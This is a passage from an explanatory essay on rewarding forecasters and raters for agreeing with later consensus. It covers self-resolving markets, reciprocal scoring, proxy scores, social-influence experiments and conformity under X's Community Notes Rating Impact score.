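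*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is a logarithmic scoring rule, averaged over the two outcomes with the final forecast as the weights. The average is the negative cross-entropy. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

The obvious problem is that the last reporter has read everyone else's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a market stands at 50% and the first reporter's evidence could justify a forecast of either 49% or 99%, but in fact justifies 49%. The second reporter, who is also the last, knows almost nothing. Under cross-entropy alone, an honest 49% scores −0.693. A false 99% scores a better −0.055, because it convinces the second reporter and the two nearly agree on a confident forecast. This is the steering described in the previous section. Hiding the forecast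 from the second reporter would instead tempt the first to shade it towards whatever people believed at the start.

The flat fees solve this by putting distance between each paid reporter and the last one. At least *k* people with evidence of their own report in between or at the end, and what they know gradually drowns out a lie. Let Δ be the gap between what a reporter expects the final forecast to be and what she believes herself. Then

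|Δ| ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence and δ measures how informative the least informative person's evidence is. If everyone's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, η and δ are both 0.2, and 21 later reporters are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If it points the right way only 60% of the time, the same formula requires 149.

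Fewer people can be enough to keep someone honest when her evidence could only have been one of two things. She can't plausibly exaggerate a little, so to lie she has to claim the opposite of what she saw. By another of their theorems, six later reporters make that lie unprofitable in both of my examples, the 80% case and the 60% case.

The result is a truthful equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest and expects honesty. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number, but then almost nobody would improve on the previous forecast, so almost everyone would be paid zero. The fixed endpoint also matters, because if the organiser scored each person against someone a fixed even number of places later, people could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts.

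### When rhetoric moves the last reporter

The proof assumes that everyone is a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs, and that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once we know the truth. Under these assumptions, the last reporter treats the columnist's forecast as one piece of evidence among dozens, but a real person may remember her brilliant essay and forget the other evidence.

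Suppose the market on whether the drugs are safe stands at 50%, and the columnist believes 60%. If half of any exaggeration survives into the final forecast, her best report is about 82%, which pays 0.055 on average, compared with 0.020 for reporting 60%. If only a twentieth survives, her best report is 60.5%, which is close to what she believes. In the theorem, adding reporters makes the surviving fraction tiny, but this fails if the added reporters have all read the essay. Twenty people persuaded by the same argument don't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence, so a larger *k* may do little to protect the market.

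Reporters may fail to correct a skewed record even when they understand each other's motives. In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) model people who take turns endorsing one of two accounts, after seeing earlier endorsements and some private evidence. Being right is worth 1, and endorsing the favoured account is worth an extra *v* whether or not it is true. With *v* = 0.2, people endorse the other account only if they are at least 60% sure of it. Everybody knows this and discounts the endorsements accordingly, yet the group can still settle on the false account. A larger *v* makes this more likely if strong evidence is rarer than weak evidence, but can make it less likely otherwise. A self-resolving market has some protection, because an exact probability reveals more about a person's evidence than a choice of side does. It loses that protection if people report only which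 side they are on.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and says the market would be hard to run with open entry. One person with many accounts could report many times, and perhaps last. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, ending with trusted people, or scoring each market against a separate one whose members cannot see it. Averaging would reduce the influence of one eccentric last reporter, but it would not help if several final reporters shared a bias, for example because they admire the same columnist.

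They consider experiments the most important next step. Existing experiments mostly concern simpler, "self-resolving" markets, which settle at a price set by the traders themselves, so a manipulator who moves the price also moves the payout. *Self-resolving information markets* puts forward the "face value" hypothesis that people will trade in these markets as if the facts would settle them, and its laboratory traders did behave much as they would in an ordinary market, which the facts do settle. In an experiment on guessing the share of black balls, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. The same review suggests that the traders may not have understood the difference, and reports that self-resolving markets did slightly worse in a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues. I would not expect traders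 to keep missing the difference when the stakes are large and they have had a few weeks' practice.

### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

Another approach is to choose the reference panel carefully. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pay each person for getting close to the other group's median.

They explain the incentive with an example in which three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say 0, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. They win a prize only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable if everybody expects it. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the other two know that somebody does, only 500 million is stable, because any other answer would differ from hers. This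 assumes that serious modelling leads everyone to the same number.

Study 1 tested the incentive on ten questions whose answers became known within weeks, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and COVID-19 cases in India on June 30, 2021. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible forecasts. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier forecasting tournament. In the control group, the prizes went to random winners. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so a more negative number means a smaller error.

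| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Paying forecasters for agreement improved their best guesses almost as much as paying them for accuracy, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). When forecasters also had to say how uncertain they were, paying for agreement produced about two-thirds of the improvement that paying for accuracy did, a significant difference (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that people will work to find the truth when their pay depends on matching experts.

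The superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, and the participants, who filled in an online survey, had no way to influence them. The study therefore doesn't show that a group can stay accurate when its members are paid only to match one another.

### Two teams forecast the pandemic

Study 2 did use two teams scored against each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how many Americans COVID-19 would kill in 2020 and 2021, and how those numbers would change under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams worked for two weeks without contacting each other. Members worked alone for four days before they could see their own team's forecasts.

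The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their median estimates of deaths prevented in 2020. Both thought that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths. Their pooled estimate for that combination was over 40,000, which nobody can check directly. Later research broadly supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters' ranking implied.

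The forecasters agreed closely about the policies but made large errors about total deaths. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. That was near their 75th percentile, so the 2020 error was not extreme. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

The teams used published epidemiological models, clinical studies and news stories, and may have agreed because they read the same ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that a match between the forecasts and the best paper on the subject would not be very impressive, since a forecaster could find that paper and copy its results. Two teams that did this would also match each other, without communicating or adding any evidence.

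### Four ways to game it

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which people might depart from honest forecasting. One is that a forecaster who thinks the other team is biased can copy the bias. They propose using forecasters with strong records, who have less bias to copy. Astral Codex Ten describes the alternative, in which good forecasters correctly predict that bad ones will give a bad answer, and everyone converges on it.

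A forecaster may also ignore something she knows because she expects the other team not to know it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for obscure articles but is much weaker for unusual insights. If each person has a 1% chance of finding an insight, the whole team misses it about 61% of the time. Even when somebody finds it, the team's median will barely move unless that person persuades the others.

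The third problem is laziness, which they would counter by making contributions to team discussions visible and holding competitions for the best-argued rationales. The fourth is collusion, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Anonymous membership and more teams would make that harder. The worry is realistic. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of the related problem in which people judge rivals for a prize, reports that entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured their friends and family.

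After Study 2, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their behaviour. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven, more than a third of this carefully chosen group, said they sometimes had not. By their own estimate, their reports usually differed little from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

Forecasters' skill at predicting each other has since been used as evidence about the risk of human extinction. A tournament on existential risk asked people to predict both the events and other participants' forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did so worst put it at 7%. Among domain experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The author takes this as a sign that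 people with lower estimates better understand their opponents' arguments. That may be so, but anyone with typical views can predict other people well by assuming that they think alike, so the pattern would look much the same if the people with high estimates were right.

### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

Proxy scores need no special payments or teams. They rate forecasters against the crowd's average forecast until the real outcome arrives. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, illustrate this with the question of when one of them will finish his dissertation. He gives a 15% chance that he will finish before the end of the year, and a crowd of experts gives 25%. His Brier score, summed over both answers, will be 1.445 if he finishes in time and 0.045 if he doesn't. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected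 score of

0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395.

By the algebra for proper scoring rules, this equals 2(0.15 − 0.25)² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.75. The second term is the same for everyone, so on a single question the score ranks people only by how close they are to the crowd. Someone who gave a 5% chance would score worse, at 0.455, even though that forecast would be more accurate than his if the dissertation was late.

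Himmelstein and colleagues tested the method on 406 people recruited online, who forecast politics, markets and COVID-19 in up to five rounds. Among the 175 who took part in every round, average proxy scores correlated with average real accuracy at 0.66. The researchers also split 11 questions into two sets in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one set predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as real accuracy on the first set did.

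A single forecaster with a top proxy score was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. Because the same person came first in every round, the researchers checked for luck by drawing people at random from the top 50, and the advantage remained. It came mainly from avoiding people who make large errors. Proxy scores were worse at telling good forecasters from excellent ones, and choosing people by them was no more accurate than using the full crowd. For the assistant choosing among commentators, such a score would be more useful for ignoring the podcaster who is wildly wrong than for finding someone like Wegener.

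### Separation, skill and shared information

The positive results depend heavily on who is on the panel. Separating a source from the panel stops the source from earning credit by influencing the panel's views, but the source can still earn credit by conforming to them, as the diner's case shows. Whether conformity produces honest reports depends mostly on the panel's skill. People paid to match the superforecasters had to guess what careful, accurate people would say, and the best way to do that was usually to work out the truth. Paying people to match a credulous panel would reward them for guessing what credulous people believe.

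A forecaster who expects the panel to find the same evidence has no reason to hold it back, so wide access to evidence encourages honest reports. But it also gives everyone the same blind spots, which separate teams cannot correct. The commentators in the assistant's example share plenty of information, but they read one another and nobody selected them for accuracy, so these experiments offer little support for scoring them by later agreement.

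Even a panel with all three advantages can punish someone for being right early. A geologist in 1930 who privately believed Wegener's theory of continental drift would have earned more by saying it was wrong, because a separate panel of leading colleagues would probably have said so too.

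## Experiments on how people follow one another's judgments

Karger and colleagues kept their two forecasting teams apart, but few panels are separated this way. Commentators read one another, and diners see existing reviews before writing their own. Measuring how much early opinions shape later ones would require rerunning history with different early opinions. Experimenters can approximate this by starting several copies of a group and letting each develop on its own, or by planting an opinion at random and observing the opinions that follow.

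### Eight histories of the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The site's 14,341 visitors, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

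The eight worlds had the same songs and the same mix of listeners, but different songs became hits. A song's share of downloads varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. In every world, popular songs also led unpopular ones by more than in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random positions and then with the most downloaded songs at the top, and both effects were stronger the second time. Quality still mattered, since the songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

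Suppose a music critic privately picks a middling song as a future hit on the day the site opens. She will look like a good or bad forecaster depending on whether the song catches on in a given world, though her taste is the same in all eight. In ordinary life we see only one world and would score her on that. If the song became a hit, her success might look deserved because, as Salganik and colleagues point out, influence makes people's tastes seem more alike than they are, so hits seem predictable in retrospect.

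A song has no correct number of downloads, so the experiment can't show that influence led anyone away from the truth. It may not have changed many minds about the music either. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data as two decisions, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it afterwards. Popularity affected only the decision to listen. This influence is milder than persuasion, but it still changes the download totals, because people don't download songs they skip. A columnist could have a similar effect by influencing which drug trials her colleagues read.

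In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts inverted the song chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, this false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded less music overall, and a song's popularity reflected its appeal less closely.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that good options might recover if enough people resist the popular choice and pick what is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, so the better option can rise from a small minority into the lead. This works only if people can tell which option is better, which they can do after hearing a song but not after reading a claim about thirty years of drug use.

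### One random vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a field experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down and see the running score. The researchers randomly assigned about 100,000 new comments to receive one up-vote, one down-vote or no added vote. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the added up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25%.

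A random down-vote had no such lasting effect. Some users followed it and voted the comment down, but others voted it up to correct what they saw as unfair treatment, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The early vote was chosen at random, so it contained no information about the comment. But if the site had scored voters by how well later votes agreed with them, someone who praised comments at random would have earned extra credit because the praise made later votes more favourable, while someone who condemned comments at random would have gained nothing on average.

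One alternative explanation is that an early up-vote attracts cheerful voters without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users many times. Taylor reports that the planted votes drew attention and more voting, but that the researchers found little sign that the type of person who voted had changed. The share of up-votes changed within subgroups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

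As with the songs, nobody knows what score the comments deserved, and people risk nothing by voting. They may be more careful about their beliefs on medicine. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* cites a meta-analysis of 129 datasets in which people gave more weight to advice on subjective matters than on facts, although few of the studies compared the two directly. The experiments with songs and comments may therefore overestimate how easily people follow one another on factual questions.

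### Estimates with a right answer

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and gave five estimates for each of six questions. On some questions they saw the group's average after each round, on others they saw everyone's estimates, and on the rest they saw neither. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

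A few guesses were far too high and distorted the ordinary average. For the murder question, that average was 838, while the true answer was 198. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so is less affected by huge guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to measure the group's accuracy, and compared the conditions in three ways.

- Estimates became much more alike when students saw other people's answers, but the group's error did not fall significantly.
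- The truth moved towards the edge of the estimates. In a group of 12, the truth is most central when six estimates lie on each side of it. With social information, the number on the smaller side was lower by about one.
- The students became more confident than those who saw nothing, even though the group had barely improved.

An outsider who saw these later estimates would find a dozen confident people in close agreement, and might trust them more than before. The group's error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, but this may have been luck. The average they saw was usually too high and their typical guess was too low, so moving towards the average tended to help.

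The researchers also removed four estimates that they call "fun moves", in which participants who were shown only the average entered an absurdly large number to see how far the average would jump.

This was a small experiment with students from one university, who exchanged numerical answers without giving reasons. Lorenz and colleagues found that the harm was less severe for easier questions and among people more confident in their answers.

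### Why following others can still be sensible

The title of that paper suggests that influence makes people less accurate, but the same data allow a more cheerful reading. For any group,

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of their opinions.

If opinions converge while the group's average opinion stays the same, the members must become more accurate on average. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that members can become more accurate even if the group's average opinion becomes less accurate.

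Suppose the drugs will seriously harm 10 patients in a thousand, and four commentators estimate 4, 8, 12 and 20. The estimates average 11, which has a squared error of 1, while the individual squared errors average 36. Now suppose the commentators converge as in DeGroot's model, where people repeatedly average one another's opinions. One commentator has five-twelfths of the influence, and the other three share the rest equally.

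| Member with the extra influence | Final consensus | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| The one who said 4 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| The one who said 8 | 10.3 | 0.1 |
| The one who said 12 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| The one who said 20 | 13.0 | 9.0 |

Even in the last row of the table, the average member's squared error falls from 36 to 9, although the group's error rises from 1 to 9. Giving influence to an accurate person does not always help. Because the group's average was too high, the member who said 8 pulls the consensus towards the truth, while the equally accurate member who said 12 pulls it away. The member who said 4 also improves the consensus, despite being less accurate than either.

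Pilgrim and Becker put this in a formula. The shift in the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the starting opinions, is

*c* × *r*,

where *c* measures how unequal people's influence is (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and *r* is the correlation between influence and starting opinion. In the last row, *c* is 0.38 and *r* is 0.88, so the average moves by 0.34 standard deviations, or 2 patients. If everyone has equal influence, *c* is zero and the average stays put. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) goes as far as calling the question of whether influence helps or harms a crowd "ill-defined", because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with.

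Pilgrim and Becker tested the argument by reanalysing 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment. Opinions became more alike in 90% of the trials. People who revised their estimates usually improved, and even the most accurate quarter of participants were likely to benefit. But in groups with one dominant member, people did no better than chance if the group's average got worse. In separate estimation games, *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that people who gave more weight to the average improved more between the first two rounds, with correlations of 0.41 in one game and 0.22 in the other.

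So the commentators in the assistant's example may be right to read one another. But the assistant needs to know what they would have thought separately, and it loses some of that information each time a commentator sensibly revises a judgment after reading the others.

### When influence is earned

An agreement score does less harm if the people who persuade others usually know more. In the earlier example of one loud source and ten quiet ones, the loud source had 60% of the influence and an expected squared error nine times each quiet source's. If we swap the errors, so that the loud source is the accurate one, her expected squared distance from the consensus is 0.304 and each quiet source's is 8.784. The score now ranks the sources correctly. It exaggerates her lead, because she appears about 29 times as good as each quiet source when she is nine times as good, but that would be acceptable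 for an assistant that only needed to identify whom to trust.

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that more accurate people can have more influence. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Some groups had a decentralised network, in which the same number of people observed each member. Others had a centralised network with one dominant member, and members of the control groups did not communicate. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and to network positions.

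The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised groups. In the centralised groups it was more likely to get worse, and the result depended heavily on how accurate the central person was. Because the central person was chosen at random, this shows the effect of unearned influence. Outside the laboratory, people often become prominent partly because they know something, so a celebrity might do less harm than a randomly chosen person, but might do more if their fame comes from being entertaining.

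The decentralised groups improved because accurate people changed their estimates less. In DeGroot's model, if everyone divides the rest of their attention equally among the other members, a person's influence is proportional to

1 / (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the weight they keep on their own opinion. Someone who keeps 80% therefore has twice the influence of someone who keeps 60%, even though they have the same audience.

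Accurate people have good reason to keep more. Pilgrim and Becker derive the best weight for a person to put on their own estimate, assuming that it is independent of the group's average:

group's expected squared error / (person's expected squared error + group's expected squared error).

An expert with an expected squared error of 1 should keep 80% of her own view when the group average has an error of 4. A layperson with an error of 16 should keep only 20%. If both do this, the expert's greater accuracy gives her four times the layperson's influence.

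*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians who revised their diagnostic assessments after seeing those of their peers. The less accurate clinicians made larger revisions (p < 0.001). Such correlations may arise partly because people far from the truth are often far from their peers too, and so have more room to move. To show that accurate people are more stubborn, a researcher has to compare people who start equally far from their peers.

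The benefit to the group is also less reliable than the benefit to individuals. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not clearly improve. Most of this evidence also lacks the most relevant measure here, the correlation between a person's accuracy and their influence. Pilgrim and Becker say they could not calculate it from their six datasets because they could not measure each person's influence from the data.

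The formula for influence also applies to people who are stubborn without being accurate. A podcaster who keeps 80% of his own view because he never doubts himself has as much influence as an expert who keeps 80% of hers because she has read the trials.

### Confidence without accuracy

*Own and others' confidence in social information use* describes two experiments in which participants had no information about how accurate other people were. Those people's confidence had the most influence on participants who were unsure of their own answers. According to the paper, anyone can exploit this by projecting confidence, particularly online, where people take little time to check.

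Agreement can raise people's confidence, as the Zurich students showed, which makes confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) examines where people's confidence comes from. Participants were less confident when messages between them were noisy and when their peers disagreed more, which is reasonable. However, they were more confident when the whole group had the same anchor (a starting point that pulls estimates towards it), because a shared bias makes people agree and agreement reassures them. Participants who were further from the truth were only slightly less confident, and that relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

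Agreement can increase confidence even when a question has no right answer. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media users* (2025), people gave opinions about inkblots, rated their confidence and then saw comments that promoted one opinion. Those who had been confident in a different opinion were less likely to switch to the promoted one. People whose opinion matched the comments were more confident in it. Both groups would look like independent thinkers with firm views, though inkblots have no right answer.

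### When persuasion follows the truth

People have some ability to tell when to change their minds. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made a visual judgment and then received advice from another person or a computer algorithm. The advice contradicted 36% of their choices, and they reversed about 30% of those. They were more likely to reverse a choice if it was wrong or if the task was harder. However, they had just seen the picture themselves, so they had evidence to compare with the advice.

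Feedback lets people learn whose advice is good. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 participants across two experiments to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Each participant then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. They measured influence as how far the participant moved toward the adviser's answer, as a share of the distance between that answer and the participant's first one.

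Each participant worked with seven advisers, completing 54 trials with each. Some advisers were more or less accurate than the participant, some were more or less confident, and one matched the participant's performance. After every trial, the participant saw the correct direction.

Participants adjusted how much they relied on each adviser to suit that adviser's strengths and weaknesses, and this generally made them more accurate. But compared with a statistical model that made the best use of the same information, they gave too much weight to their own judgments, which reduced their accuracy especially with the better advisers. Telling participants how good they and the adviser were did not remove the errors, nor did showing them the right answer every few seconds. The columnist's readers get no such feedback about the drugs, and have to judge her by her confidence, her arguments or her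 record on other subjects.

Good arguments are probably the best reason to think that influence is earned, but most of these experiments excluded them. Music Lab showed download counts, the news site showed scores, and the Zurich students saw only numbers. Three of the six papers that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed let people talk, two through text chat and one face to face. People who revised their estimates after these discussions usually improved, even when the group's average got worse. But the same was true in decentralised groups that exchanged only numbers, so the improvement does not show that the arguments helped.

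## Community Notes: rating the raters by the final verdict

Students in the Zurich experiment earned money only for being close to the truth, yet their estimates still converged. Raters in Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), have a reason to converge, because they gain standing when they match the final verdict on a note. This agreement score covers about 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can study how the score works and how it may affect people.

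### How a note reaches the public

The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, as AI systems also have since July 2025. Other contributors rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked, so the algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

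*r* = μ + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *g*ₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and *h*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *g*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoint, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's helpfulness, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, is *i*ₙ. The algorithm infers all of these from the ratings, without information about anyone's politics.

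Suppose μ is 0.2 and two raters of average generosity have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. For a partisan note with *i*ₙ = 0.1 and *g*ₙ = 0.8, the model predicts ratings of 0.94 from the first rater and −0.34 from the second. For a note with *i*ₙ = 0.6 and *g*ₙ = 0, it predicts 0.8 from both. X shows a note to the public only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *g*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

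The verdict also depends on how many people rate the note, because the algorithm keeps *i*ₙ close to zero until enough ratings arrive. As Laprevotte shows, if a note's ratings exceed what generosity and viewpoint explain by *d* on average, then after *k* ratings

*i*ₙ = *d* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

A note with *d* = 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, and a note with *d* = 0.5 needs 36.

Most notes never get a verdict. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2025 snapshot in which 7.9% of notes were rated Helpful and 4.0% Not Helpful. The other 88.1% had the status "Needs More Ratings".

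### Credit for matching the verdict

In September 2022, the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, new contributors need a Rating Impact of at least 5 before they can write notes.

A related score determines whether a person's ratings count fully. The September 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's helpfulness as

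(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of the rater's valid ratings and *s* is how many of those matched the final status. The penalty term *h* counts the notes that the person rated helpful but that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. The algorithm scores notes in two rounds, and raters below 0.66 drop out of the second. Someone with 24 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.80, but a single abusive note would cut that to 0.47. The reference panel therefore consists largely of people who agreed with its earlier verdicts.

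A rating is valid only if the rater made it before the note first received a status and within 48 hours of the note's creation, after which X releases the rating data. This prevents raters from copying the verdict, but they can still guess it. They can also affect it, because their own ratings count towards it. If nothing else changes, switching one rating from 0 to 1 raises the *i*ₙ of a note with 36 ratings by about 0.02. An early rating may also affect who rates next, because Community Notes chooses which notes to show raters based partly on each note's current status and helpfulness score.

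The rule on early ratings has one exception. If a note switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings made before the latest switch become valid, as long as they meet the 48-hour limit. Some of those raters will have already seen the note shown publicly.

The main parts of this system still seem to be in place. The threshold of 0.40 remains, and a note's status locks two weeks after its creation. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. X also shows some notes to raters at random, so these raters do not choose which notes to judge. Laprevotte reports that about 91% of their Helpful or Not Helpful ratings on published notes were Helpful.

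### What changed after September 2022

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Rating Impact made people conform. They ran X's December 2022 code on the ratings available at the end of each week from June 2022 to May 2023, and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022. They use "minority" to mean raters on the less populated side of the viewpoint axis.

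| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Tweets whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Tweets whose first note became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Model's average squared error on the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

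The correlation covers 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. It compares *f*ᵤ · *g*ₙ, the match between rater and note, with the rating the person gave. Before October, people mostly rated notes from their own side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful. Afterwards they did so less consistently, and the drop in the correlation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004).

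As the new rule took effect, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among established raters, who had joined before the change, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among newcomers. With a 2025 version of the code, the fall among established raters was only three percentage points.

Notes on all topics became more likely to earn Helpful status, but those on controversial topics gained less. The gap between controversial and other notes widened by 8.8 percentage points in the first 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1) and by 11.9 points in the following 14 weeks. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 points relative to other raters, with no significant change in how many notes they rated overall.

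Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these patterns with a simple model. A rater has a private opinion *r*\* of a note and expects the verdict to be *m*. The rater wants to report something close to both, and the cost of missing either one grows with the square of the distance. If the private opinion has weight ρ and the expected verdict has weight 1 − ρ, the best report is

*a*\* = ρ*r*\* + (1 − ρ)*m*.

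Someone who privately rates a note 0.9 but expects a verdict of 0.2 will report 0.83 if ρ is 0.9, and 0.62 if ρ is 0.6. The model assumes that ρ is lower for more controversial notes.

If everyone reports honestly, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness converge to the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, the estimates for some notes converge to the wrong value, however many people rate them. Conformity also moves a rater's estimated position towards the majority. On average, someone whose true position is *f* appears to be at

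*wf* + (1 − *w*)*c*,

where *c* is the average position of all raters and *w* is an average of ρ that gives the most partisan notes the most weight. With *w* = 0.7, *c* = 0.2 and the minority below zero, anyone between −0.086 and 0 appears to belong to the majority. The minority would therefore look smaller than it is.

### Other explanations

This shows that conformity could have produced the observed pattern, but other things changed that autumn too. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. That would help explain why notes on all topics did better. It could also have widened the gap between topics if more of the uncontroversial notes were just below the old threshold, since more of them would then have been published even if nobody changed how they rated.

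The pool of raters was also changing. The paper cites news reports that the programme expanded before the American midterm elections and that notes became visible to all American users in October. A rater's estimated position depends on everyone else's ratings, so an influx of people can shift the positions of established raters who have not changed their behaviour. The newcomers also fit the theory poorly, because about half of them were on the minority side even though they had faced the same rule from the day they joined.

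The rise in prediction error fits the model less well than it first appears. When people mix their own judgment with a guess about the consensus, some of the noise in each averages out. With ρ = 0.6 and independent noise, ratings become noisier only if the variance of the guesses is more than four times that of honest judgments. Doubling the noise would take a ratio of about ten. The model's error on the ratings it was fitted to more than doubled, and new people and new subjects seem to explain that more easily.

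The division into topics is also rough. The controversial group includes arguments over whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better footballer, while climate change is in the other group. The main classifier left 64% of notes without a topic. When it and either of two AI classifiers both assigned a topic to a note, they agreed only about 11% of the time. The gap between topics still widened with all three classifiers, which is somewhat reassuring.

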